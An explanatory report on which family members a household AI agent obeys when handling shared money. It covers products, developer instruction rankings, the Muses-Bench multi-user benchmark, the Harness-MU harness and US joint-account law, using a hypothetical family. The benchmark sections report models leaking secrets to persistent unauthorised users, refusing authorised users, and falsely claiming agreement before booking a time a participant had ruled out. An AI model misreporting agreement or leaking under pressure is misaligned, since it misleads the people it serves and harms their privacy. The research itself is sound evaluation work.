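# Whose instructions an AI agent should follow when serving a household or family

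## What a household AI agent does and whom it serves

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to carry out tasks for people, such as paying a bill or booking a flight. A household AI agent does this for a family, and some of its tasks involve the family's money. That money often belongs to more than one person, and even when it belongs to only one, others may have a say in it or depend on it. So the agent can receive conflicting instructions. For example, a husband might ask it to pay for a car while his wife wants to keep the money in savings. Or a mother might want to make a gift while the son who looks after her finances thinks she is confused.

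Banks, lawyers and courts have long dealt with disputes like these, and many of their rules also apply to household agents. But software now takes the instructions. A bank clerk who has known a customer for years might sense that something is wrong, while an agent has only the messages people send it and the accounts they have connected, and it can often act immediately.

### Products that read accounts and products that spend

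The consumer products on sale in December 2026 differ most in whether they can move money. ChatGPT's account connections cannot move money or change anything else in a user's accounts, according to OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026). Users link their accounts through Plaid, a company that connects apps to banks, and ChatGPT can then see balances, transactions, investments and debts, but not full account numbers. OpenAI opened the feature to US subscribers on its Pro plan in May and on its Plus plan in June. ChatGPT can also save what users tell it about their finances, and one of OpenAI's examples is a loan the user still owes their parents. The parents may remember the loan differently, but ChatGPT has only what the borrower told it.

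Anthropic released a test version of its equivalent, Claude Personal Finance, to paying US subscribers in November. It too connects through Plaid and is read-only. Claude can review up to two years of transactions, flag duplicate charges and list upcoming bills, but it cannot move or invest money (Keverenge, *Anthropic rolls out Claude Personal Finance with spending analysis and bill tracking*, 2026). It also cannot see investment holdings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Opens Claude Personal Finance Beta to U.S. Subscribers*, 2026).

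These features are read-only, but the same assistant may be able to spend money through an add-on. In July, Fortune (2026) reported on PayBox, an add-on from the payments company MoonPay that users can attach to Claude or ChatGPT. Users fill it from a bank account or with cryptocurrency, and the assistant can then spend the balance at any merchant set up to deal with agents. A family that has checked only the finance feature could easily conclude that its assistant cannot spend money.

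Meta launched its AI agent, Muse, for adults in the United States in September 2026. The company says that Muse can open a browser, fill out forms and negotiate on a person's behalf (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*). A second agent, Sentinel, helps keep Muse from doing anything online that the user has not approved, according to Schenck (2026), in *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse*. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has said that the company plans to fund Muse by taking a cut of transactions (*OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day*, 2026). When family members disagree about a purchase, that arrangement gives Meta a financial reason to favor those who want to buy.

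OpenAI's "dots" are agents that run continuously and take on standing responsibilities. OpenAI extended them to Plus subscribers worldwide on December 2. The examples in its *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* are household tasks: catching an unexpected rise in the internet bill, or finding that a recently bought television now sells for $300 less and starting a refund request once the user approves. According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), users define what a dot may do on its own and can add custom rules, and a separate check runs before the dot acts.

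Since November, dots have also been able to pay for purchases. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) presents a card wallet that requires a security check for every purchase. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* (2026), the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves with a face or fingerprint scan, and each approval leaves a record of what the user allowed. This approval is good evidence that the account holder agreed to the purchase, but not that the money was theirs to spend or that a spouse who shares the card would have agreed.

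*OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) quotes a company statement that OpenAI expects users to eventually hand purchases over entirely instead of checking each one. Users would approve purchases in advance within spending limits, categories or time periods. Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) had described a similar plan in June, with spending caps and restrictions on merchants. For a couple, the decision would then come when the limits are set instead of at each purchase. The partner who sets them would decide for both, perhaps months before the other notices.

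### What the banks have warned about

A card wallet cannot move savings from one bank account to another, so some customers have given an agent their password to do it. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in October that large US banks were finding outside agents inside customer accounts, generally with the customer's permission and login details. Most banks' guidelines require customers to log in themselves. Morgan Stanley has begun to block such agents, and JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi restrict them, while most banks allow read-only access or are moving towards it. Bank of America emailed customers asking them not to share their credentials, and said that those who do are responsible for the resulting activity. However, Keverenge (2026), in *Bank of America is begging customers not to hand their passwords*, points out that federal protections against unauthorised transfers still apply.

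According to Mills's report, many banks cannot tell whether an agent in an account is acting on the user's instructions. Such a bank is very unlikely to know which relative gave the instructions, so a family cannot count on it to catch an agent that has followed the wrong person.

The pressure to let agents move money will probably still grow. In *Will AI agents like Muse mean the end of personal finance?*, the pseudonymous blogger The Investor (2026) cites an estimate that £327 billion sits in accounts paying savers less than 1.5% interest, and imagines telling an agent to move spare cash to better accounts. For a single person, this mostly saves a chore. In a family, a routine search for better interest may move money from a joint account into one in only one person's name, which changes who controls it.

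### One account holder, several people

The agent usually answers to one person. Under OpenAI's account-sharing policy, an account is for the person who created it, and anyone else who wants to use the products should sign up separately. Meta gives each Muse user a separate virtual machine (in effect a walled-off computer), according to *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI does let a parent and a teenager link their separate accounts, and the parent can then manage certain settings without seeing the teenager's conversations, according to its help page on parental controls. Two spouses with a joint account, or a son helping his mother, have a different relationship from that of a parent and teenager.

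People use these products for whole households anyway. In Tom's Guide's *I used Meta Muse as an AI house manager for my family of five*, Amanda Caswell, a parent of three, describes handing Muse her family's administration, including soccer games and dentist appointments for five people.

A rule that the agent obeys only the account holder is predictable, and the provider can verify that person with a login. Relatives who object can still go to the bank or to a court, but the rule makes control of the agent depend on who signed up. If a son takes out the subscription and connects his mother's savings, the agent listens only to him about money that is mostly hers. It would listen only to her if she had signed up, even though the ownership of the money would be the same. AI developers have their own rules about which users count, but those rules only partly solve this problem.

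### Ruth's family

One family can illustrate the conflicts. Ruth is 79 and has mild memory problems. Her account holds $100,000, of which $90,000 came from her and $10,000 from her son, Daniel. Daniel is a joint owner of the account, meaning the bank lists him as a party to it and he has rights in the money, not just access to it. He also holds Ruth's power of attorney, a document that authorises him to act for her. Daniel and his wife, Priya, share a separate account. Ruth's daughter, Maya, has no formal role.

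Suppose the family uses one agent that can pay from both accounts, and all four family members can message it. Most US banks don't currently allow an agent this much access to accounts.

Each of the four might be a principal, meaning a person for whom, and on whose instructions, someone or something acts. But nobody is a principal for everything, because it depends on authority, the legal right to give a binding instruction about particular money or a particular decision. Priya has authority over the account she shares with Daniel but not over Ruth's, even if her views on it are sensible.

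Daniel's position is awkward because he has two kinds of authority over the same $100,000. As a joint owner, he can act for himself. As Ruth's attorney (the person appointed by her power of attorney), he acts for her and owes her a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act loyally and carefully for her and not for himself. When Daniel sends an instruction, he probably won't say which role he is acting in, and he may not have thought about it.

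US statutes on powers of attorney call the person in Daniel's position the "agent", so their rules about what an agent may do don't refer to software. Here, "agent" on its own always means the AI agent, and Daniel is called the attorney, which does not mean he is a lawyer.

Ruth's authority over her own money is clear enough, but her mild memory problems raise the issue of capacity, which is the ability to understand and make a particular decision when it has to be made. Ruth might be able to choose a birthday present on the same day that she could not follow the terms of a loan, so her memory problems do not determine in advance whether she has capacity for a given decision. Even a person with full capacity can come under undue influence, which is persuasion strong enough to replace the person's own will. Undue influence can make a transaction invalid even if the owner of the money explicitly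 asked for it.

Owning money, having access to it and being affected by what happens to it are also separate things. A carer who knows the PIN to Ruth's debit card has access to her money but doesn't own it. Maya neither owns the money nor has access to it, but she may end up paying for her mother's care if Ruth runs out. Passwords, linked accounts and fingerprint scans test only for access, so they give an agent very little information about who owns the money and none about who will be affected by what happens to it.

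Now suppose that these four messages arrive on the same afternoon:

1. Ruth asks the agent to send Maya $20,000 from the $100,000 account, as a gift.
2. Daniel tells it to ignore his mother's request and to move $30,000 from that account into the one he shares with Priya, to pay for a new roof on their house.
3. Priya tells it to spend nothing from the shared account on the roof, and to pay off the couple's credit cards instead.
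4. Maya tells it to stop all payments from Ruth's account to Daniel and to send her the past year's statements.

The account could cover both Ruth's gift and Daniel's transfer with $50,000 left over, so the dispute is about who decides. The easy rules don't help. If the agent follows the latest message, the result depends on who types last. If it obeys whoever has access, Daniel gets three times what he ever put in, for a roof over his own head, even though he has a duty to look after his mother's interests. Maya could have written the same message whether she is the one relative who has noticed that Daniel is taking Ruth's money or someone who has spent weeks pressing Ruth for $20,000 and wants Daniel out of the way.

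### The order of questions

An agent in this position has five questions to work through before it acts. The order matters because an early answer can make a later question unnecessary. For example, the agent has no reason to assess the memory of someone who has no say over the money. The order isn't strict, though, because someone ruled out by the first question may still supply a fact that matters to the third.

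1. Who has authority over this money? The agent has to know who is speaking and what right that person has over the particular account. Maya's instruction fails here, although her worry about Daniel is still information. Daniel's needs a closer look at how much of the account is his and what the power of attorney lets him do with the rest.
2. Can that person make this decision now? This is the question for Ruth's gift, and the answer may differ between $20,000 and $50.
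3. Is the instruction free? Ruth may understand the gift completely and still be making it because someone has frightened her or worn her down.
4. What should the agent do if it is still in doubt? It could pay, refuse, alert someone, or place a hold, which is a temporary delay on a payment while someone checks it. Each of these can harm Ruth if the agent has misread the situation.
5. What if two people both have authority, both understand the decision, both are acting freely, and they disagree? Daniel and Priya are in this position over the roof and the credit cards, and nothing in the first four answers favours either of them.

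## How AI models treat several users who disagree

If Daniel tells the agent to pay a roofer from the couple's shared account and Priya tells it to pay off the credit cards, what the agent does depends partly on which AI model it uses and how the developer trained that model to handle instructions. Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a document on how their models should handle instructions, and both documents rank the parties who can give them.

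### How the developers rank instructions

Anthropic released a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. It defines three kinds of principal: Anthropic, operators (businesses and individuals who build products on Claude), and users, who talk to Claude through those products. Claude should generally trust them in that order, though not strictly. For example, an operator may restrict what Claude does for users but may not turn Claude against their basic interests. Everyone else, such as the other side in a negotiation or the sender of an email Claude reads, is a non-principal. Claude should take a non-principal's instructions as information, not orders, while still treating that person decently.

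OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions in a "chain of command". In the October 2025 edition (OpenAI, 2025), root rules come first, and nobody can override them. System rules, also from OpenAI, come next, followed by instructions from developers (companies that build products on OpenAI's models, corresponding to Anthropic's operators) and then from users. Guidelines come last, and a model can drop these defaults when the context suggests it should. Quoted text and tool outputs have no authority unless a higher level grants it.

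| Party | Anthropic's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Company that made the model | Anthropic | Root and system |
| Company that built the product | Operator | Developer |
| Person using the product | User | User |
| Anyone or anything else | Non-principal | No authority |

Priya and Daniel are both users, so neither ranking puts one above the other. Anthropic does let an operator tell Claude how to prioritise users, and different users can have authority over different matters. In Anthropic's example, one person is in charge of a project's design and another is in charge of its resources. A company selling a household agent built on Claude could therefore tell it to let either spouse spend up to $500 from a shared account, and to get both spouses' agreement above that. Without such an instruction, Claude would have to use its judgement, because the January constitution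 has no rule for settling a disagreement between two users with an equal say over the same money.

The 2025 Model Spec has something like a tie-break, because an instruction stops applying if a later message at the same level contradicts it. If Priya writes at 2:00 and Daniel writes at 2:05, the agent follows Daniel's message and pays the roofer, unless Priya sends another message before it does. The rule works well for one person who asks for an appointment on Tuesday and then decides that Wednesday is better, but with two people it treats Daniel's disagreement as if Priya had changed her mind.

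A careful model might still avoid this mistake. OpenAI also wants models to ask questions when an action depends on assumptions about what the user wants. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a model should act only within limits agreed with the user, including limits on cost, and should prefer reversible actions. Paying a roofer is hard to reverse. But Daniel has agreed to the cost and Priya hasn't, and a rule written for "the user" doesn't settle whose agreement counts.

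The agent could wait until they agree. In the 2025 edition, doing nothing is the default when two root-level principles conflict, and here it would be safer than obeying whoever typed last. But waiting isn't neutral, because it leaves the roofer unpaid, which is half of what Priya asked for, and interest keeps building up on the credit cards.

How a message arrives can matter more than when it arrives. If only Daniel has a login and Priya's objection reaches the agent by email, Anthropic's constitution would make her a non-principal, and her words would have no authority under the 2025 Model Spec.

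OpenAI revised the Model Spec in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says models now need good judgement for situations their instructions don't cover. The revision has five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that care includes attending to the circumstances of people whom the model's actions affect. Care could therefore cover a spouse who isn't a user. OpenAI also updated the chain of command and added guidance on how models should use memories and earlier conversations to understand what people want.

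The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new versions of OpenAI's Model Spec and found them similar in philosophy and in practice (Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*), so the rule about later messages has probably survived. He mainly criticizes the new examples because many have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. A disagreement between spouses about their own money is one such case.

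### Why models expect one user

Even a good written rule would have to work against the way developers build and train models. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, trace the problem to the format of conversations. Each message in a chat carries a label for its source, usually "system", "user" or "assistant". A second user normally has no separate label. If Priya and Daniel both write to the agent, the software typically combines their words into one "user" message and puts a name in front of each part, so the model has to interpret the names as ordinary text.

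Training reinforces this. Developers first train a model to imitate one example reply for each prompt. Then they usually train it on people's preferences between replies, using a reward model that gives each reply *y* to a prompt *x* a single score, *r(x, y)*. The reward model learns to score preferred replies higher by maximising log σ(*r(x, y⁺)* − *r(x, y⁻)*), where *y⁺* is the reply people preferred, *y⁻* is the one they rejected, and σ converts the difference into a probability. But a single score can't show that a reply confirming payment to the roofer is good for Daniel and bad for Priya.

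Yang and colleagues describe the multi-user task differently. Each user *i* has their own measure *Uᵢ(a)* of how good an action *a* would be. The agent looks for the action with the highest weighted total, *w₁U₁(a) + w₂U₂(a) + …*, among those that the rules on authority and privacy permit. This keeps Priya's interests separate from Daniel's, but someone still has to choose the weights. The researchers set them in advance, and how to choose them is a question for theories of combining preferences.

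### What Muses-Bench tests

Yang and colleagues built Muses-Bench, a set of tests in which one model serves several simulated coworkers at a company. They tested 26 models on three tasks.

In the instruction-following task, between two and ten colleagues make requests, and the model has to follow the person with more authority when requests conflict. For example, a chief executive might order a halt to a project while an engineer asks to continue it. Each person has an authority rank from 1, for an intern, up to 10.

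This task has two scored parts. In 304 scenarios, the model lists which requests it would accept. Its F1 score for this part is twice the number of correctly accepted requests, divided by the number it accepted plus the number it should have accepted. If a model should accept four requests and accepts three of them plus one it should have refused, it scores 2 × 3 / (4 + 4), or 75%. In another 1,298 scenarios, the model has to carry out the instructions, and a program checks what share of the requirements, such as a 100-word limit, it meets.

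The access-control task has 216 scenarios. In each, the model holds confidential information, such as a salary database, and a list of the people who may see it. The model then talks to authorised and unauthorised people for up to ten rounds, and in many scenarios an unauthorised person tries to persuade it to reveal the information. The privacy score is the share of unauthorised people who fail to get the information, and the utility score is the share of authorised people who get it.

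In the coordination task, also with 216 scenarios, the model schedules a meeting. Everyone states their availability at the start in half of the scenarios, and the model has to ask for it in the rest. The model succeeds if it chooses a time that suits everyone who is required to attend.

These are the results, in percent, for the four models with the highest average scores:

| Model | Choosing instructions (F1) | Carrying them out | Privacy | Utility | Coordination |
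|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |

Newer models did not always do better. GPT-5.1 scored 94.5% at choosing instructions, its successor GPT-5.2 scored only 57.1%, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.9%. A family's agent could therefore get worse at handling disagreements when the provider updates its model, even if it improves at other things. Newer models have come out since these tests and may well score higher. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November and plans to retire GPT-5.6 Sol from ChatGPT's chat feature on December 23, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*.

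### What happens when users disagree

Nearly every model carried out instructions less accurately when users disagreed. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell from 94.2% on compatible requests to 86.8% on conflicting ones, and Qwen3.5-397B's fell from 92.4% to 82.0%. GLM-5.3 declined less, from 94.2% to 91.2%. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, dropped from 86% to 62%.

Disagreement may not explain the whole drop, because the compatible and conflicting requests come from different scenarios. Yang and colleagues checked this with four older models by presenting only a top-ranked person's request in the conflicting scenarios. Accuracy rose by 11 points for Qwen3-30B and by about 6 for GPT-4o-mini, barely changed for GPT-5.2, and fell by 7 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the competing requests caused the whole drop, all four models should have improved.

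A further experiment tested whether models follow the authority assigned to each user or assume that senior people are in charge. The researchers gave the most junior person the highest authority and stated in the prompt that authority depended on who owned the task, not on job title. Three of the four models performed just as well, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell by 6.7 points. A model that assumes senior people are in charge might defer to whichever relative sounds most senior, probably Daniel in Ruth's family.

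### Privacy, usefulness and long conversations

In the access-control task, models that kept secrets well often refused people who were entitled to the information. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9% on privacy but only 60.4% on utility. Claude Sonnet 5 helped authorised people more often, scoring 84.1% on utility and 91.1% on privacy. In a household, an agent like GPT-5.6 Sol would almost never show Maya her mother's statements, but it might also refuse to show them to Ruth. GLM-5.3 scored above 90% on both measures, so strong privacy doesn't have to mean low utility.

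Privacy also tended to get worse as conversations went on. Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 99.7% in the first round to 91.1% in the tenth. Claude 3.5 Haiku fell from 97% to 82% by the fifth round and then stayed there. This is worrying for families, because relatives can keep asking for months. If an agent refuses Maya once, that is only weak evidence that it will refuse her the tenth time.

Having each family member talk to the agent alone may make it more helpful, but won't necessarily make it better at protecting private information. When the researchers removed the other people from the conversation, all four models they tested became more helpful to authorised users. GPT-5.2 improved most, from 60.3% to 99.5%. However, GPT-5.2 leaked information in 32% of scenarios when it was alone with an unauthorised person, after leaking nothing when authorised colleagues were also present. Claude Sonnet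 4.5, by contrast, protected information better without the other people.

### Coordination

Scheduling was the hardest task. GLM-5.3 had the highest success rate, 80.1%. It succeeded 85.2% of the time when everyone gave their availability at the start, and 75.0% when it had to ask for it.

Keeping track of different people seems to be the main difficulty. When Yang and colleagues had one organiser speak for everyone, with the same calendars and constraints, success rose by 15 to 32 points in the four models they tested this way. Llama-3-70B, an older model, sometimes announced agreement when there was none. In one case, a participant had said that a time was impossible because of essential maintenance. The model told him it had found a time that worked for him, then booked the time he had ruled out.

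The exact success rates depend on which model simulates the participants, and they fell by 3 to 28 points when a weaker model did so. Still, a false report of agreement would be serious in a household. If an agent tells Priya that she and Daniel have agreed on the roof, she may stop objecting before she learns that they haven't.

### Why a family is not a workplace

The scenarios in Muses-Bench are synthetic. Human raters mostly found a sample of 60 plausible as depictions of workplaces, which have ranks. Muses-Bench specifies who outranks whom and measures whether the model follows that order, but it doesn't test whether the model can work out who should have authority.

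Any fixed ranking of Ruth's family would give bad results. Putting Daniel first would let him spend his mother's money on his own roof, while putting Ruth first would let her decide how Daniel and Priya spend theirs. The access-control task is closer to family life because its permissions depend on the information in question rather than on rank, but it covers only seeing information, not spending money.

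Yang and colleagues do not recommend the ranking for real use. They argue that users should be able to contest the assistant's decisions, and that authority should come from an explicit policy that people can inspect, based on ownership, delegation and consent. All three apply to Ruth's family, because Ruth owns most of the money in her account, she has delegated some decisions to Daniel, and a gift to Maya needs Ruth's consent.

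### Putting the rules outside the model

The simplest way to give an agent such a policy is to write it into the model's instructions. Yang and colleagues tried this with a verified list of each user's identity, role and authority, and a procedure for resolving conflicts. These instructions raised accuracy by 7.3 points for Qwen3-30B and lowered it by 5.8 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, with no clear effect on GPT-5.2 or GPT-4o-mini. An agent may therefore not follow a family's rules even when it has been told them.

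They also tried a gate, a program that removes everyone except the top-ranked users before any requests reach the model. They tested it on only two models: accuracy rose from 49.5% to 64.8% for GPT-4o-mini but fell from 60.3% to 55.2% for Qwen3-30B, although the fall could be due to chance. The gate relies on the test's record of who ranks highest, so it is an experiment rather than a working product. The researchers point out that filtering can also remove context the model needs. In Ruth's family, a gate that deleted Maya's order to stop payments would also delete her warning about Daniel.

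Fan, Nie and Dai (2026), in *Harness-MU*, move more of the work into software around the model. Their system has four parts:

1. A Gatekeeper looks up what each user may see, using a policy that someone has supplied in advance.
2. A Mediator plans how to respond to each user. It uses an AI model, but it cannot change the permissions or the ranking.
3. A separate Worker, also an AI model, answers each user without seeing the other users' conversations.
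4. A ComplianceChecker, which is ordinary code, inspects each reply. It replaces a reply that contains forbidden information with a refusal, and sends back a reply that breaks an instruction for correction.

If Maya asked for Ruth's statements, the Gatekeeper would find that she had no permission to see them. The Mediator would plan a polite refusal, perhaps with an offer of other help, and a Worker would write it. If the reply included Ruth's balance, the ComplianceChecker would catch it.

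Fan and colleagues tested the system with four models on the instruction-following and access-control tasks from Muses-Bench. All four reached a privacy score of 100% and became more useful. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's utility score rose from 59.7% to 98.9%, and the score of GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, rose from 25.7% to 58.9%. Accuracy on conflicting instructions improved from 87.0% to 97.4% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and from 30.9% to 78.1% for GPT-4.1 nano. The system uses more computation because each user needs a separate Worker. However, the Workers run at the same time, and in DeepSeek-V4-Pro's access-control test the system finished 11% faster than the single model.

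The system was almost certain to get a perfect privacy score, because the ComplianceChecker searches replies for the exact protected text and the test counts a leak only when a reply contains that text. But family secrets rarely have fixed wording. If the agent told Maya that her mother could afford about a year in a good care home, it would reveal Ruth's approximate balance without stating it.

The accuracy results have a similar weakness, because the ComplianceChecker corrects replies using the same automatic checks that later grade them. But those corrections added at most 8 points for any model. GPT-4.1 nano gained 47 points on conflicting instructions, so most of its improvement came from the other parts of the system.

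Harness-MU would still leave Priya and Daniel's dispute unresolved. Its Mediator always follows the highest-ranked users, so if the couple rank equally, it would have to follow both Daniel's instruction to pay the roofer and Priya's instruction not to.

For Ruth's account, the ranking matters less than the permissions the Gatekeeper looks up, which someone has to set correctly before the agent starts work. Daniel's entry would need to separate what he may do as a joint owner from what he may do only as Ruth's attorney. No AI model or harness can determine this by itself, because it depends on the law and the documents Ruth signed.

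## Joint accounts: who owns the money and who may move it

Suppose Daniel and Ruth have a joint account holding $100,000, only $10,000 of which came from Daniel. If he tells the agent to withdraw $60,000, the bank will probably pay, because a joint owner can usually withdraw any amount. But in most US states, $50,000 of the withdrawal would still be Ruth's unless he could prove that she meant him to have it.

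The law can give both answers because it treats whom the bank may pay and which account holder owns the money as separate questions. Many US rules on both questions come from the Uniform Probate Code, a model law that states can adopt in whole or in part. Maine and other states have enacted its rules on joint accounts.

### What the bank may do

The Maine Legislature's *§6-222. Payment on multiple-party account* lets a bank pay any joint owner who asks, even if another owner is incapacitated, so the bank doesn't have to consult Ruth before paying Daniel. Once the bank has paid according to the account's terms, the Maine Legislature's *§6-226. Discharge* protects it from any claim for that money, whoever owned it.

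Ruth can end this protection for future payments by writing to the bank to object. After the bank has had a reasonable chance to act on her letter, it pays Daniel at its own risk. Once it has written notice of a dispute, it may also refuse to pay anyone, without liability. Apart from court papers, only a written objection from a party to the account removes the protection, so a phone call from Ruth, a cashier's suspicion or a letter from Maya, who isn't a party, would not. California law goes further. After a bank there receives written instructions, it may pay only as they direct until the owners' rights are settled, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Probate Code*.

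If Ruth tells only the agent to stop Daniel's withdrawals, the bank has received no notice and can safely go on paying him. The agent would need to tell her this, and could help her write a letter to the bank.

Contracts can leave owners unsure what the bank will do. *Joint Bank Accounts* (Weisbord and Sterk, 2026) quotes a 2023 JPMorgan Chase agreement that gives each joint owner "complete control over all of the funds". If one owner asks the bank not to pay another's transactions, the bank may block the account but doesn't promise to.

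### Who owns the money

Between the owners, the Code's starting point is what each person put in. The Maine Legislature's *§6-211. Ownership during lifetime* defines a person's net contribution roughly as follows:

net contribution = deposits by or for the person − payments to or for the person + their share of interest − their share of charges

While all the owners are alive, a joint account belongs to them in proportion to their net contributions, unless clear and convincing evidence shows that they intended something else. That standard is higher than the usual civil test of more likely than not. Payments to or for one owner don't reduce another owner's net contribution.

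Leaving interest and charges aside, Ruth owns $90,000 of the account and Daniel owns $10,000. How Daniel uses the $60,000 determines what each of them owns afterward. If he pays Ruth's care home, the payment is for her, so her contribution falls to $30,000 and his stays at $10,000. If he spends it on himself, he has used his own $10,000 and $50,000 of hers, and the $40,000 left in the account is all Ruth's. An agent therefore needs to know what a withdrawal is for as well as who asked for it. By the same arithmetic, the $30,000 Daniel wanted for his roof includes $20,000 of his mother's money, while Ruth's $20,000 gift to Maya would come entirely from her own share.

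The Code does not fully address what Ruth can do if Daniel takes too much. Its official comment leaves such withdrawals to each state's general law. Law professors Weisbord and Sterk call this perplexing because these are among the most common disputes between living owners. In states with the net-contribution rule, courts generally hold the person who took too much liable for conversion, the civil wrong of treating someone else's property as one's own. California's *Probate Code section 5301* (Public.Law) fills the gap by letting the other owners keep an interest in an "excess withdrawal" unless clear and convincing evidence shows that the parties agreed otherwise.

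In *McDaniels v. Rutter*, a 2021 Pennsylvania case, Michael had added his girlfriend, Heather, to his bank account. They broke up three years later, but her name stayed on it. Nine years after the breakup, he deposited a $700,000 inheritance, then moved it to another account. Heather claimed half, arguing that the deposit had been a gift to them both. She lost because she had contributed nothing and couldn't prove that he had intended a gift.

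Sometimes the evidence of a gift is stronger. In *Shourek v. Stirling*, an Indiana case from 1993, a widow had added her late husband's niece to her accounts. The niece withdrew money four hours before the widow died, and the estate sued. The widow had chosen an account with unrestricted withdrawals after bank staff explained the options. She had also given the niece her house keys and told her where to find the passbooks. The state's supreme court ordered a trial on whether the widow had meant to make a gift during her lifetime.

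Daniel could likewise say that his mother wanted to help with the roof, and he might be right. Courts often have to work out what a depositor intended after the depositor has died, but Ruth is alive, so the agent can ask her.

Because Daniel and Priya are married, the law presumes that each contributed half of the money in their joint account unless one of them proves otherwise. Proving otherwise can take detailed accounting. In *Estate of Cowling*, a 2006 Ohio case, a husband had moved assets out of the couple's joint brokerage accounts for the benefit of his children from an earlier marriage. His wife's accounting expert traced 74% of the assets in the children's accounts to her contributions, and the jury found that she had lost $255,354.

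The Code has no such fallback for a mother and son. Ruth and Daniel's neat split would be unusual in practice, because a real account may take in pension payments and pay for groceries for twenty years. An agent that can see only the past two years of transactions can't work out how much each owner has contributed since the account opened. It could keep a reliable record from the day the family connects the account, but it would still need an agreed starting balance for each owner.

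### How the answer changes by state

Weisbord and Sterk list 27 states, plus the District of Columbia, that use the net-contribution rule. A minority of states, including New York and Michigan, treat a joint account more like jointly owned land and usually presume that the owners have equal shares. Some courts go further and let either owner take everything. In *Mack v. Mack*, a 2015 Delaware case, a mother couldn't recover money her daughter had withdrawn from an account they had held together for 25 years.

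If Daniel spends the $60,000 on himself, Ruth's position depends heavily on which approach applies:

| Starting rule | Daniel's share of the $100,000 | How much of the $60,000 Ruth could reclaim |
|---|---|---|
| Net contribution, as in Maine | $10,000 | $50,000 |
| Equal shares, as in New York | $50,000 | $10,000 |
| Either owner may take everything, as in *Mack v. Mack* | Up to all of it | Nothing |

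Evidence of what Ruth intended when she set up the account can change any of these results, so even an agent that knows which state's law applies has only a presumption.

In community property states, such as California, most of what either spouse earns during the marriage belongs to both. Under the Montana Legislature's *72-6-216. Community property and tenancy by entireties* (2023), depositing that money in an account doesn't change who owns it. California's model wording for a spouses' joint account with survivorship rights, set out in Public.Law's *Probate Code section 5203*, presumes that the money is community property. So an owner's name may not be on the account. If Priya's salary went into an account in her name alone, Daniel might own half of it without having access, and an agent that checked only the account title would miss him.

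A joint owner's creditors may also be able to take the money. According to Weisbord and Sterk, courts in most states presume that the debtor owns the whole account unless the other owner proves that some of it is theirs. Connecticut doesn't give the other owner that chance. In 1997 its supreme court let a husband's creditor take an entire joint account, although his wife had allegedly contributed 70% of the money. Daniel's creditors could therefore take Ruth's savings that Daniel himself had no right to spend. Florida protects married couples by presuming that they own a joint account as a unit, so creditors of only one spouse can't reach it.

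### Accounts opened for convenience

Many older people add a son or daughter to an account so that someone can pay the bills if the parent is ill. They want the child to have access to the money but not to own it. New York has a type of account for this purpose. Under the New York State Senate's *Accounts for convenience only*, money deposited in two names "for the convenience" of the depositor still belongs to the depositor, and the law doesn't treat half of it as a gift.

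The Uniform Probate Code offers a similar arrangement. The Maine Legislature's *§6-205. Designation of agent* lets all the owners sign a document naming a helper who isn't an owner. The model form in the Maine Legislature's *§6-204. Forms* states that these helpers can make transactions but have no ownership and no rights at death.

But many families use an ordinary joint account instead. Courts can look beyond what an account is called, and they often consider how the helper behaved. In *Estate of Nickles*, a 2016 Iowa case, an elderly woman opened a joint account with her caregiver, who later claimed half of the money. The court decided she had opened it for convenience, partly because he had never used it for himself. In *Estate of Haynes v. Gaines*, a 2023 Ohio case, an elderly couple added a woman to their account only to help with their finances and medical bills. She was liable for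 more than $83,000 in wrongful withdrawals.

Banks do little to record what the owners want. In a small test, Weisbord and Sterk sent testers to open joint accounts at six banks in three states, including large banks such as JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America. None of the banks asked where the money came from, and none appears to have offered a set of choices like the Code's. The documents the testers received said that either owner could withdraw money, but didn't explain the owners' rights against each other. A household agent therefore can't tell from the word "joint" on a connected account whether Daniel is a part-owner or a helper.

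Michigan's statutory form has boxes for who owns the money during the owners' lifetimes: one person, the other, both equally, or both in some other proportion. When Ruth and Daniel connect the account, an agent could just as easily ask each of them the same question separately. Their answers wouldn't bind a court, but they would be better evidence of ownership than most families have.

Weisbord and Sterk would discourage joint accounts outside marriage. They argue that a power of attorney can give a helper access, and that a payable-on-death account can pass the money to a named person when the owner dies. This seems right for Ruth's family. Daniel already has her power of attorney, so he doesn't need to be a joint owner to pay her bills.

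### When one owner dies

Under the Maine Legislature's *§6-212. Rights at death*, money in a joint account normally goes to the surviving owner, unless the account terms exclude this right of survivorship. If Ruth died, Daniel, as joint owner, would usually receive the whole $100,000. Maya would get none of it, even if Ruth's will divided everything equally between her children.

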